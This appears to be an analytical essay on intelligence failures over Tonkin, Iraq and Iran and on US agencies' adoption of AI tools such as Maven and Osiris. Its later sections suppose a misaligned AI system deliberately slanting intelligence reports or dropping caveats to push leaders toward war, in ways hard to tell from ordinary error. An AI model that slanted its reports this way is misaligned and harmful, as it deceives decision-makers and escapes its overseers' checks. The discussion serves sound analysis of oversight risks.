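The president had been reading about Iraq's weapons long before the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) was written. At a hearing in September 2002, Senator Richard Lugar remarked that Bush did not have the benefit of an NIE on Iraq. Tenet replied that he saw the president every morning, six days a week. The President's Daily Brief (PDB) was therefore partly a substitute for an estimate, but it did not go through the same joint review.

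The commission found that articles in the brief cited multiple sources without making clear that they relied very heavily on one. If the brief contained an article about Iraqi germ trucks in March, another about railway cars in April and a third in May about the agents they produce, the president would reasonably conclude that the evidence was growing, though all three could come from the same man in Germany answering more questions. The commission also found that some of the titles were more alarming than the articles themselves. Some articles used information from a known fabricator months after the notice about him.

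Readers added to the repetition by asking questions. If a senior official asked a briefer for more on the mobile laboratories, the answer often came as another article or memorandum, which also went to other readers. They would see more reporting on the subject and might infer that it had become more important, when the reporting had increased only because a colleague had asked a question.

The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) opens with a letter in which the commissioners told Bush that the daily briefings had "overstated the case" that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programmes. The commissioners had seen only a limited selection of the articles in those briefings, and the White House did not let the Senate Intelligence Committee see any. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many articles relied on Curveball or how much they influenced the president.

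### The doubts that never reached Powell

Around the time the agencies finished the estimate, the head of the CIA division that dealt with the German service had lunch with one of its representatives and asked for access to Curveball. By his account, the German told him not to bother, saying that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that the German service would deny having said so. The division chief passed this on but thought it "no big deal", because he too wrongly assumed that the agencies had many other sources.

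On 19 December 2002, a CIA officer argued at an agency meeting that nobody should rely on Curveball. The agency had not vetted him, the Germans had doubts, and his reports had improved suspiciously over time, then tailed off once he had the right to stay in Germany. A CIA biological weapons analyst answered that his information was detailed, accurate and supported by another source. An assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, had called the meeting and regarded the analyst as the "master" of the case. The assistant began his memorandum the next day with the finding that American and allied services had judged Curveball credible, and gave five reasons. Later, in a section of questions and answers, he mentioned that the Germans might be lowering their opinion of Curveball.

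Powell spent several days at the CIA in late January and early February, trying to remove doubtful claims from his speech. The division chief says he crossed out the Curveball material in a draft and told McLaughlin in person that Curveball could be a fabricator. McLaughlin remembers no such meeting and says he would never have let the material through if he had heard this. But two colleagues recall the division chief telling them about the conversation at around that time. On 27 January, the CIA's station in Germany had also warned headquarters that the Germans could not verify Curveball's information.

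The night before the speech, Tenet phoned the division chief about another matter. The division chief says he mentioned that the German reporting had problems, and that Tenet replied "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Tenet denies that they discussed it. The commission could not resolve these contradictions, but it was confident that McLaughlin had heard some version of the doubts. It also noticed that the criticism became milder when people wrote it down and as it moved up the hierarchy. The commission found no evidence that anyone passed the criticism on to Powell.

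Nobody warned Powell about the fabricator from the Iraqi National Congress either. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the fabrication notice attended the meetings on 2 and 3 February to check the speech. He did not realise that one of the claims under discussion came from that source, because his service had not reviewed the material beforehand.

Sorted by task, as for Tonkin, the failures were these:

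- Translation: Curveball's answers passed through German and back into English, causing some misunderstandings.
- Source vetting: Defense HUMINT left it to analysts, who could test the story but not the man.
- Fusion: analysts treated three single reports, one of them from a known fabricator, as confirmation of Curveball.
- Labelling: the agencies called him "credible" when they meant plausible, and cited multiple sources when they relied on one.
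- Drafting: "cannot confirm" became "has" as authors reused earlier conclusions without the doubts attached to them.
- Review: the agencies held one coordination session, and the people there did not know how weak the sources were.
- Correction: Defense HUMINT announced that a source was a fabricator but left his report in circulation.
- Briefing: headlines and repetition made one source look like many, and nobody told Powell about the doubts.

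## Would better intelligence have changed those decisions?

Even if NSA had kept the word "comrades" in its translation, and somebody had told Powell that Curveball was probably lying, Johnson might still have bombed North Vietnam and Bush might still have invaded Iraq. If so, an AI system that slanted the same reports would have had little influence on either decision.

Intelligence can affect a war decision in at least four ways:

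- It can cause the decision, if the leader would not have used force without it.
- It can remove a doubt that is holding back a leader who already wants to act.
- It can set the timing, so that an attack comes sooner or later than it otherwise would.
- It can justify the decision to people whose support the leader wants, such as legislators, allies and voters.

These effects overlap. If a president needs a vote in Congress to go to war and wins it because of intelligence, that intelligence has also helped cause the war.

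### The strike on North Vietnam

Johnson approved the August 1964 strike before NSA issued its "two ships" translation, and he had other reasons to act quickly. Hanyok notes that Johnson was campaigning against Barry Goldwater, a hawkish Republican senator, and could hardly risk looking weak. Hanyok also mentions a suggestion that Johnson used the first alert as an excuse to get a resolution through Congress. The Gulf of Tonkin Resolution gave Johnson the freedom to act in Southeast Asia that Hanyok believes he had wanted.

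Hanyok nevertheless finds it hard to imagine the strike without the intercepts. Well before Johnson's decision, the mistaken alert from Phu Bai had put the destroyers' crews on guard. Without it, they might not have opened fire. If they had, Johnson would have had only a commander's reports of confusing radar contacts, many of which the commander himself doubted.

Once officials had both the alert and the translation, they could explain away details that didn't fit. For example, the North Vietnamese had apparently claimed to have shot down two American planes, but no pilot had reported a loss. Officials could suppose that the enemy had mistaken flares for falling aircraft.

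More accurate intelligence would probably have delayed the strike. McNamara was already holding the aircrews back, and Herrick had suggested searching the area for wreckage in the morning. The search would have found none, making it much harder for Johnson to order retaliation. The delay is less likely to have kept the United States out of a larger war. The patrols and commando raids had already led to one real fight, on 2 August, so another incident could easily have given Johnson an occasion to escalate.

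Johnson's attitude also affected what people told him. Ray Cline, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, recalled that officials had orders to give the facts without elaborating on the evidence, because Johnson "did not like to deal with uncertainties". Cline said this long afterwards, when it reflected well on him to have doubted the attack. But if he was right, better analysis would not have been enough unless someone had also told the president about doubts he didn't want to hear.

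### The invasion of Iraq

Paul Pillar coordinated the intelligence agencies' assessments of Iraq from 2000 to 2005. Pillar (2006), in *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, argued that intelligence on Iraq's weapons did not drive the decision to invade. Carnegie Endowment's *Pillar of Truth* (2006) quotes his most striking piece of evidence, which is that no policymaker in the administration asked him for an assessment of Iraq until a year into the war. (Congress had requested the October 2002 estimate.)

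Pillar also notes that the Clinton administration and most Western governments shared Bush's belief that Iraq had weapons, yet many people abroad and at home preferred inspections and sanctions. He thinks the Bush administration chose war because it wanted to shake up the politics of the Middle East. Even the flawed estimate gave reasons to wait. The agencies judged in it that Iraq was probably several years from a nuclear weapon and was unlikely to use its supposed weapons against the United States unless the regime was in mortal danger.

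The comparison with other governments shows that believing Iraq had the weapons was not enough to make a country choose war, but not that Bush would have invaded without that belief. Intelligence could also have influenced him even if he didn't request any, since he received the President's Daily Brief regardless. Pillar has a personal stake in his account, which makes assessments he helped produce look less damaging. Bush had the opposite incentive, to emphasize the role of intelligence, when he said in January 2006 that "the data showed" Saddam Hussein likely had such weapons.

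In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, Pillar said that analysts free of political influence would probably have reached much the same judgments about the weapons, with different caveats and emphasis. A realistic improvement would therefore have been a warning that the claim about mobile laboratories rested on one man nobody had vetted. A president who already wanted to remove Saddam could have accepted that warning and invaded anyway.

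The agencies did better at predicting what would follow an invasion. Pillar says their work as a whole implied that the United States should avoid war, or at least prepare for a messy aftermath. Those assessments relied almost entirely on history, culture and other open information, and the administration went to war anyway.

There is stronger evidence that leaders used intelligence to justify the war. Joshua Rovner, in a 2011 essay for the foreign policy think tank FPRI, describes how the American and British governments enlisted their intelligence agencies to overcome scepticism at home. The CIA's public White Paper included colour photographs of old chemical munitions and satellite images of suspected weapons sites. Senator Bob Graham, a leading critic of the administration, called it a "vivid and terrifying case for war".

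In London, a member of the prime minister's communications staff suggested interesting the media by issuing a similar dossier in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which produces Britain's joint assessments. He wrote that the more the government advertised that "unsupported assertions" came from intelligence, the better. Tony Blair then told Parliament that the intelligence was "extensive, detailed, and authoritative", although it was none of these.

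Rovner thinks that when leaders published the intelligence to persuade the public, they also made the agencies less willing to reconsider it, because changing their minds would have meant admitting a public mistake. When United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq before the invasion and found no sign of a revived weapons programme, American and British analysts did not seriously revisit their assumptions.

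### What the Robb-Silberman commission did not examine

The Robb-Silberman commission concluded that the agencies "did not make or change any analytic judgments in response to political pressure". The president's order setting up the commission did not direct it to examine how policymakers used the intelligence they received, though people sometimes cite its finding as if it cleared the Bush administration of misusing intelligence. Media Matters' *Wash. Times falsely claimed new intel report* reproduces an interview in which Laurence Silberman, the co-chairman, was asked whether Bush and others had left out the agencies' caveats in public. "We duck," he answered. "That is not part of our charter."

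The commission's findings therefore cannot show whether intelligence caused the war or only helped win support for it. *You Can't Handle the Truth* (Cirincione, 2005) adds that the commissioners apparently did not question the president, the vice-president or any other senior official outside the intelligence agencies.

Even the finding on pressure is less conclusive than it sounds. Pillar says the commission and the Senate Intelligence Committee in effect asked analysts whether anyone had overtly pressured them, and unsurprisingly the analysts said no. Influence is usually subtler. The commission noticed that drafts that suited the policy got through review more easily than drafts that didn't, but according to Pillar it did not ask managers why. He thinks the managers wanted to avoid giving policymakers unwelcome papers.

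Rovner goes further and says that pressure from the summer of 2002 produced more ominous conclusions, partly through repeated questions on the same subjects. One of his examples is the October estimate's figure of up to 500 tons of chemical agent. Earlier estimates had gone no higher than 100 tons, and analysts based the new upper limit on Iraq's stockpile before the 1991 Gulf War, not on new information. But the CIA's analysts had already hardened their wording on biological weapons by October 2001, so pressure that began the following summer cannot explain that change.

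Cirincione's most troubling example is two CIA analysts who lost their posts after challenging the weapons claims, one of them over Curveball. Their treatment may explain why the CIA was slow to admit its mistakes, but they made their challenges after the invasion, so it could not have influenced the decision to go to war.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

On 25 March 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the agencies continued to assess that "Iran is not building a nuclear weapon". When reporters reminded President Trump of this on 17 June, he replied, "I don't care what she said", and insisted that Iran was very close to having one. The United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites later that month. FactCheck.org's *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability* records both statements.

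Trump may still have been relying on some intelligence. PolitiFact cites General Michael Kurilla, the American commander for the region, who said on 10 June that Iran could produce its first weapons-grade material in about a week if it decided to. PolitiFact also quotes an expert who thought Trump and Gabbard could both be right, because being able to make the fuel for a bomb is different from deciding to build one. Trump emphasised what Iran could do and dismissed the judgment about what it had decided. The strikes went ahead despite an accurate assessment of Iran's intentions, and the estimate of its capability may have encouraged them.

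On 28 February 2026, the United States joined Israel in a wider war against Iran. The White House's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) gives four aims: destroying Iran's missiles and missile industry, destroying its navy, stopping its allied armed groups from attacking American forces, and ensuring that Iran never obtains a nuclear weapon. *US intelligence agencies 'not responsible'* (Watkins, 2026) reports that the White House also described an "imminent nuclear threat" on 1 March.

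Gabbard's written testimony of 18 March undercut that claim. In it, she described Iran's enrichment programme as "obliterated" by the 2025 strikes and said there had been no efforts to rebuild it (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). But she left that passage out when she spoke, and instead told senators that Iran had been "trying to recover" from severe damage to its nuclear infrastructure (Gabbard, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026).

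Senator Mark Warner asked whether Gabbard had omitted the paragraph because the president had spoken of an imminent threat. She said time was running long, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Gabbard Dodges Questions on Whether Iran Was 'Imminent Threat'*. Lack of time could explain cutting a passage, but not replacing it with one that leaves a different impression. Both statements can be true if Iran was repairing something other than its enrichment plants, but a senator who heard only the spoken one would probably think the programme was coming back.

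Gabbard also declined to say whether the agencies had found an imminent threat, arguing that only the president could determine that. Joe Kent, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, who resigned the day before the hearing, said Iran "posed no imminent threat to our nation" (Kim, 2026). John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, told the senators that he disagreed with Kent and that Iran had posed an immediate threat, according to Fox News' *Gabbard defers to Trump on 'imminent threat'*.

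Warnings about the war's consequences did not prevent it either. Responsible Statecraft's *Like Iraq, key intelligence before Iran strikes was ignored*, a commentary critical of the war, discusses a National Intelligence Council assessment that even a large assault would probably not topple the regime. Trump also received warnings of major casualties and regional attacks, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard warned Donald Trump an Iran attack could close Hormuz*. He may have weighed these warnings carefully and accepted the risk. The public record includes officials' statements but very little about what he read or how he used it.

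Trump also relied less on Congress than Johnson or Bush, who both obtained resolutions before expanding or starting their wars. On 1 May 2026, two months into the Iran war, Trump claimed that a deadline for Congress to approve it did not apply because hostilities had "terminated", according to PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026). A president who goes to war without such a vote has less need of intelligence to persuade legislators.

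### When slanted reports would matter most

The evidence for each of the four effects differs from case to case.

| Decision | Caused it | Removed a doubt | Set the timing | Justified it to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike on North Vietnam, 1964 | In part, through the false alert | Yes, through the "two ships" translation | Yes, since McNamara held the strike until he was surer | Yes |
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | Disputed | Not clearly for Bush; possibly for others | Little evidence | Yes, and this is the best-supported effect |
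| Strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Possibly, through the one-week estimate | Yes, for estimates of capability |
| War with Iran, 2026 | No clear public evidence | No clear public evidence | No clear public evidence | Weakly, since the White House's claim went beyond the written assessment |

All four decisions ended in the use of force, which biases the comparison. If a president drops a plan for war because of an assessment, there may be no inquiry and little public record. These four American cases therefore show that leaders can disregard intelligence that goes against what they want, but not how often intelligence changes decisions.

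An AI system that exaggerated a threat would have little effect on a president firmly opposed to war, who would probably question the report or set it aside. It would have more effect on someone who was undecided, or who wanted to act but was not quite sure. McNamara was in that position on the afternoon of 4 August, when a faulty translation was enough to end the delay. A leader reluctant to fight may also readily accept a report that plays down an enemy's preparations.

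If an AI slanted its reports towards what a leader already wanted to do, the slant would also be hard to detect afterwards. Investigators would find that the leader had wanted to act all along, and might reasonably conclude that the reports made no difference.

Even if a president has already chosen war, legislators and allied governments may still be undecided. They can rarely check secret intelligence for themselves, so slanted reports could win their support. This would change the outcome only if the president needed that support.

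Earlier intelligence also helps shape leaders' leanings. By 2002 most Western governments took it for granted that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, partly because of years of intelligence reports. A slight but consistent slant in routine reporting could therefore influence what a president assumes long before he faces a decision about war.

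## Which of the tasks that failed are now given to AI tools?

American agencies are adding AI to the same routine reporting that shapes a leader's assumptions between crises. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in a speech on 9 April 2026 that the agency had more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The projects included language translation and data processing, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which cites Politico.

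Accounts differ on how much people contributed to that first report. Semafor says there was no human involvement and The Decoder calls it fully autonomous, but SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, a summary by the organisation that hosted the speech, calls it "AI-assisted". An analyst who chose the sources and checked the draft against them would have had a chance to catch a slant, but with no human involvement, nobody would have compared the text with the evidence. None of the accounts says what the report was about or who read it, so the report is only weak evidence that the CIA sends policymakers unreviewed analysis.

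### What the CIA plans next

Ellis wants AI "co-workers" in every analytic platform by about 2028. They would "draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards", which are the agencies' rules on matters such as describing sources and expressing uncertainty. The AI tools would also sort incoming material, flag trends and help to verify findings. Within a decade, Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

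Ellis said the AI co-workers "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That is hard to reconcile with having them draft key judgments, the lines that busy readers of the Iraq estimate relied on. An analyst who edits an AI draft starts with its choice of headline and verb, and may never consider others.

CIA director John Ratcliffe told technology companies on 30 June that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach and would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go" (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026). Acquiring a technology for the whole agency used to take as long as 24 months, and a security assessment then added at least nine more. Ratcliffe wants to complete most acquisitions within six months. He did not say whether the six months include the security assessment, or whether anyone tests a model for slant.

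Two years earlier, John Beieler, then the AI lead at ODNI, sounded warier. *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) reports that he did not want agencies to deploy a model quickly and discover years later "some emergent behavior that we did not anticipate". He and Ratcliffe worked for different offices under different presidents, so the contrast does not show that anyone changed their mind. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the agencies to acquire AI faster, according to *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026). The article also relays reports that NSA would start setting up a new centre for AI in October.

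Ratcliffe promised that people would still make the decisions, since "only people can decide which path to follow". However, Insurance Journal (2026) notes that guidelines for using AI tools did not directly specify how much human involvement they would require.

### Translation and sorting

Translation is the clearest example of a task that failed in the past and is now given to AI tools. Bajak reports that the CIA was already using older kinds of AI for translation before Linda Weissgold, its head of analysis, retired in 2023. The NSA has the automatic translation program described earlier. Neither Bajak nor The Decoder reports what share of machine translations a linguist checks against the original, and without that figure outsiders can't tell how closely people supervise the work.

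A translation program might well have avoided one of the Tonkin mistakes. *Dong chi* is an ordinary Vietnamese word, and a program given that sentence alone probably wouldn't have translated "comrades" as "ships". *Hanh quan* is harder, because its meaning depends on what the boats were doing. A program that prints a single English sentence has to pick one of the two meanings, as the Marines at Phu Bai did. Its designers could make it print both, but someone sorting millions of messages may not want two versions of each.

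Direct translation from Arabic could have avoided the intermediate German translation of interviews with Curveball, the engineer behind the claims about mobile laboratories. It would have required recordings of those interviews, and Germany controlled access to him.

Agencies also use AI for sorting. Under Weissgold, the CIA had a system that alerted analysts outside working hours to potentially important developments. Because the details were classified, the alert contained only an instruction to come in and look. This is a useful safeguard, even if nobody designed it as one, because it sends the analyst back to the original. The Phu Bai alert, by contrast, gave Captain Herrick an interpretation without the intercept. Bajak wrote in 2024 that officials expected generative AI, the kind that writes text, to enhance such processes. If an alert came with a written summary, the analyst would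 have less reason to open the intercept.

A program that ranks messages by its own translations can carry translation errors into the ranking. Like the stations at Phu Bai and San Miguel, it would put messages that read as alarming ahead of those that read as routine. An analyst who worked from the top down would then see many more false alarms than missed threats.

Satellite images also need sorting, because there are far more of them than analysts can study. In December 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses them for the US government, asked companies to propose a generative model that would answer spoken or typed questions about its images. Its director of innovation, Mark Munsell, told Bajak that existing models "don't understand the basics of geography". That April he had said the government had modelled and labelled only about 3 percent of the planet. Analysts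 already knew about the wall that blocked the path of Curveball's supposed trailers and dismissed it as a possible trick, so a model that found the wall might not have changed their minds.

### Source vetting

The tasks now given to AI tools overlap much less with source vetting. Defense One and The Decoder do not list it among the tasks for the planned co-workers, and the published work on AI and intelligence from human sources consists largely of proposals. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, mentions a 2025 proposal in which the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) outlined how officers who run human agents could work in a "human-machine team". The article predicts that AI will make electronic communications less secure, which would make old techniques such as dead drops relevant again. If so, meeting a source in person may become more important.

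AI could help much more with the desk work of vetting than with the fieldwork. A language model could compare all of Curveball's reports and list the contradictions in an afternoon. It could also search published papers for the same details, to check whether he might have read them there. But the evidence that exposed him came from records and people who had known him, and someone has to obtain such evidence before software can use it.

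AI could also affect how agencies correct bad reports. Ratcliffe described a "data sprint" at the CIA to standardise its data and make it easier to find and use. If programmers link every report to later notices about its source, an analyst who opens a fabricator's report will see the warning that was missing in 2002. Improving only the search would make the withdrawn claim easier to find but leave the warning separate from it.

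### Fusion and the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System has an unusually detailed public record for a fusion tool, mainly because American officials have promoted its role in the war with Iran. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find possible militant hideouts in drone footage. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Palantir, a data company, has since expanded it into a system that combines many kinds of information.

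Suppose the foreign general's missile launchers leave their sheds. A satellite photographs one on a road, a sensor picks up a radar signal nearby, and a listening station intercepts a call. Maven can take in all of this, along with drone video, maps and written intelligence reports. It combines the material into a "common operating picture", a shared display of where forces are. A commander can then ask for a list of missile batteries ranked by strategic importance. For each target, Maven can propose the unit best placed to strike it, the munitions to use and the direction of attack. After a strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

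By this stage the intercepted call may be one of several inputs behind a symbol on a screen. It is unclear from Klare's description whether the commander can open the original. That depends on the commander's access and on how Palantir and the military have set up the display.

Defense officials say that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day, and that they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of the war (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Reading that much text at two minutes a page would take 25,000 people working eight-hour days, so human users see what the software selects. The officials have an interest in defending the programme, and their figures measure volume rather than accuracy. Klare reports that it is unclear whether AI played any part in the strike on a school in Minab on the first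 day of the war.

ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, a profile of the Pentagon's chief AI officer, lists the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and parts of the intelligence agencies as Maven users. About 5,500 Marines used it in one month last summer, and on 1 October a new licence opened it to every command in the Marine Corps. The expansion covers its unclassified, secret and top secret versions, according to an anonymous source quoted by DefenseScoop and relayed in The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*. The Marines have also replaced their manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application, so units now write their accounts of events in the same system that combines them with other information.

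NATO's European command bought Maven in 2025 and announced in June 2026 that the system was fully operational, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, citing Reuters. Germany and France have not adopted it for their own forces, partly because they worry about depending on an American company. Less is public about how the secret services of American allies use AI. Semafor notes that Britain's MI6 was using it in 2024 but doesn't say for what.

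Maven is therefore an imperfect match for the intelligence fusion that failed over Iraq. Its users mostly decide what to hit in a war that has already begun, whereas the 2002 estimate addressed whether a weapons programme existed. Maven's work is closer to the task in the Gulf of Tonkin, where officials had only hours to work out what had happened at sea. A system like Maven could have shown the ships' radar contacts beside the pilots' reports of an empty sea, which might have strengthened the doubts. But it could also have shown the Phu Bai alert, the sonar contacts and NSA's translation as three signs of one attack. To prevent that, the display would have had to show that the alert had already led the crews to expect torpedo boats.

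### Summaries, drafts and briefings

By 2024, thousands of analysts across the 18 agencies were using Osiris, a CIA tool that writes annotated summaries and answers follow-up questions. It drew only on unclassified public or commercially available material. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, would not tell Bajak whether the agency was using generative AI for anything major on classified networks. Since then, Ellis has announced the AI-generated report, and SCSP's summary mentions ChatDIA, a tool that technical teams are deploying with military commands. Neither Ellis's reported remarks nor the summary shows how much classified drafting these tools do.

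Osiris's annotations would have helped with some of the Tonkin errors. A sceptical reader could have followed a reference from the "bombers" in NSA's summary to the merchant ship's original report. But annotations point only to the sources for what a summary includes, so they would not have revealed the 53 reports that NSA left out of its October chronology.

Checking drafts against tradecraft standards has a similar limit. A program could have flagged that the Iraq estimate called Curveball "credible" without explaining the word, or that the key judgments lacked a hedge found in the main text. That would have been an improvement, and quick enough to repeat after every edit, including the late ones that a CIA analyst had wanted time to reread. However, the program could not have detected that nobody had vetted Curveball unless someone had recorded that in the file. The same AI tools may also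 write the drafts they check, and a model that tends to omit a certain kind of caveat may be poor at detecting when one is missing.

The CIA's announcements don't mention AI in the President's Daily Brief. Wayne McCool, a retired CIA executive, said at the April summit that analysts should be free to experiment without exposing "unrefined outputs to policymakers", in SCSP's paraphrase. Weissgold doubted in 2024 that any president would accept a conclusion whose only explanation was that "the black box just told me so". Both were talking about output that the president would know came from AI. But if an analyst adopts a sentence written by AI and editors keep it in the daily brief, the president will read it as the agency's own view.

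### Matching the failures to the tools

The last column of this table names the person best placed to see the original material, though that person may not always look at it.

| Task | Failure over Tonkin | Failure over Iraq | AI tool used or planned | Human who still sees the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | A voyage became an attack, and comrades became ships | Answers passed through German into English | In use at NSA and the CIA | A linguist, if someone sends the item to one |
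| Sorting | The alarming reading went out hours before the harmless one | No close counterpart | In use for intercepts and alerts; wider use planned at the CIA | The analyst who opens a selected item; nobody for the rest |
| Source vetting | No counterpart, since the evidence was intercepts | Defense HUMINT left vetting to analysts | Proposals (weak match) | The officer who meets the source, who may work for another country |
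| Fusion | Two unrelated messages became one | Three single reports seemed to confirm Curveball | Maven in use, mainly for military operations (partial match) | Specialists at the agency that collected each item |
| Summarising | Most of the contrary reports stayed out | Articles cited many sources but relied on one | Osiris in use on open material | An analyst who follows the references |
| Drafting and review | The October chronology used 6 of 59 reports | "Cannot confirm" became "has" | One AI-generated CIA report; co-workers planned by about 2028 | The analyst in charge, if there is one |
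| Correction | Nobody withdrew the first alert | A fabricator's report stayed in circulation | CIA data project that might help (weak match) | The office that issued the report |
| Briefing | Experts told Johnson that "comrades" could mean boats | Nobody told Powell about the doubts | No announced use in the daily brief (weak match) | Usually nobody in the room |

In both cases, the failures in different rows came from different people. The linguists who merged two messages did not write the October chronology, and Curveball's German interviewers did not draft the estimate. These people had different habits and blind spots, so those working on one step might question a mistake made at the step before. If agencies give the tasks in several rows to the same AI model, they lose some of that variety.

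### Who supplies the models

The military has already depended heavily on one company's model. *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it's deemed firm a supply-chain risk* (Manson and Eastland, March 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude was the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud until early 2026. Claude had been part of Maven since late 2024, and people familiar with the matter called it central to operations against Iran.

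Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and when talks failed, it declared the company a supply chain risk. President Trump ordered every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's tools. OpenAI and other companies have since taken on some of the work Anthropic did, and GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal, offers models from OpenAI, xAI and Google. Ellis said the CIA would use several suppliers because it "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to constrain it.

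The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and courts have reached different results under them. In August a federal judge in California ruled against the government under the first, finding that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic and could not articulate a basis for thinking it would sabotage its model. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion under the second by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic had acted without bad motives. It held that the second law does not require bad motives, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

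Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a filing in its support by 17 former officials. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) still predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

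Part of the September ruling concerns how a supplier can shape what a model does. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the version of Claude already deployed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. By that reasoning, any company that trains and updates a model has influence over it, including those replacing Anthropic. The judges also gave weight to occasions when Claude had refused a request. The person making a request can easily see a refusal, but may not notice that a summary has left out a caveat.

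Having several suppliers protects an agency if one of them withdraws or the government bans it. It would also help against slant if analysts gave the same intercept to two suppliers' models and compared the results. It would help much less if one company's model translated the intercept and another's summarised the translation, because the summary would be based on the first model's choice of verb.

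## How could slanted AI output change an assessment, and how would it differ from ordinary error?

An AI tool can mistranslate a verb or drop a caveat without any aim of its own. Researchers have measured how often such tools make these errors, but in news, science and medical texts rather than intercepts or agents' reports. A misaligned system's deliberate distortions could be mistaken for such errors.

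### Words with two meanings

AI translates everyday sentences so well that the best models score almost the same on the standard tests. For *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) therefore collected 3,456 passages that models get wrong. Contributors wrote a correct translation of each passage and one or more rules that any good translation had to meet. A passage qualified only if most of the AI translations broke a rule. On the 911 passages used for scoring, the best model passed about 42 percent of the time and Google Translate about 2 percent. The contributors' translations passed about 99 percent of the time, but a passage could enter the collection only if its human translation passed.

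These figures show that double meanings still cause trouble for models, but not how often a model would mistranslate a typical message, because the contributors chose passages that models fail. One passage is a Latin oracle given to a man going to war. Depending on where the reader pauses, it means either that he will return and never die in battle or that he will never return. Most models translated only the reassuring version.

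Giving the models the contributors' rules raised their average pass rate from 7 to 90 percent, partly because some rules revealed the answer. When the models wrote their own rules first, they reached only 13 percent. A linguist's note that a verb has two meanings could therefore prevent many errors, but somebody has to notice the problem in the original language. A second AI model may miss it. When six models graded the translations without seeing the rules, all six scored the best AI system above the human translators.

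Rerunning a translation is also a weak check. In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) had several models translate ambiguous Chinese sentences 50 times each. One phrase can mean "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". A smaller version of the model Qwen3 chose the first meaning all 50 times, and a larger version chose the second all 50 times. Both versions had produced a mixture of the two meanings before their developers trained them to follow instructions. These were small, freely available models, and the leading commercial ones may behave differently. But an analyst who reran either version would see the same answer every time and could easily mistake that consistency for accuracy.

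### From "may" to "is"

The agencies' wording on Iraq hardened from "cannot confirm" to "has" as authors reused one another's conclusions. AI models produce a similar drift when they rewrite text. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, gave five models sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. The models paraphrased each sentence or rewrote it for a general reader, and another model judged whether the new version sounded more or less certain than the original. (The judging model matched the average opinion of 129 human raters better than a typical rater did, but the raters often disagreed with one another.)

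When the models paraphrased scientific findings, they changed the level of certainty in 38 to 64 percent of sentences. When they rewrote the findings as news, the figure reached 75 percent for one model. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Larger models still changed the certainty of 46 to 70 percent of the news versions. The rates were lower for radiology reports, and much lower when the models worked on whole documents instead of single sentences.

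Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 percent of the medical sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. An intelligence report is also rewritten several times before it reaches a president, but errors do not always accumulate with each rewrite. For the scientific sentences, nearly all the change came in the first paraphrase.

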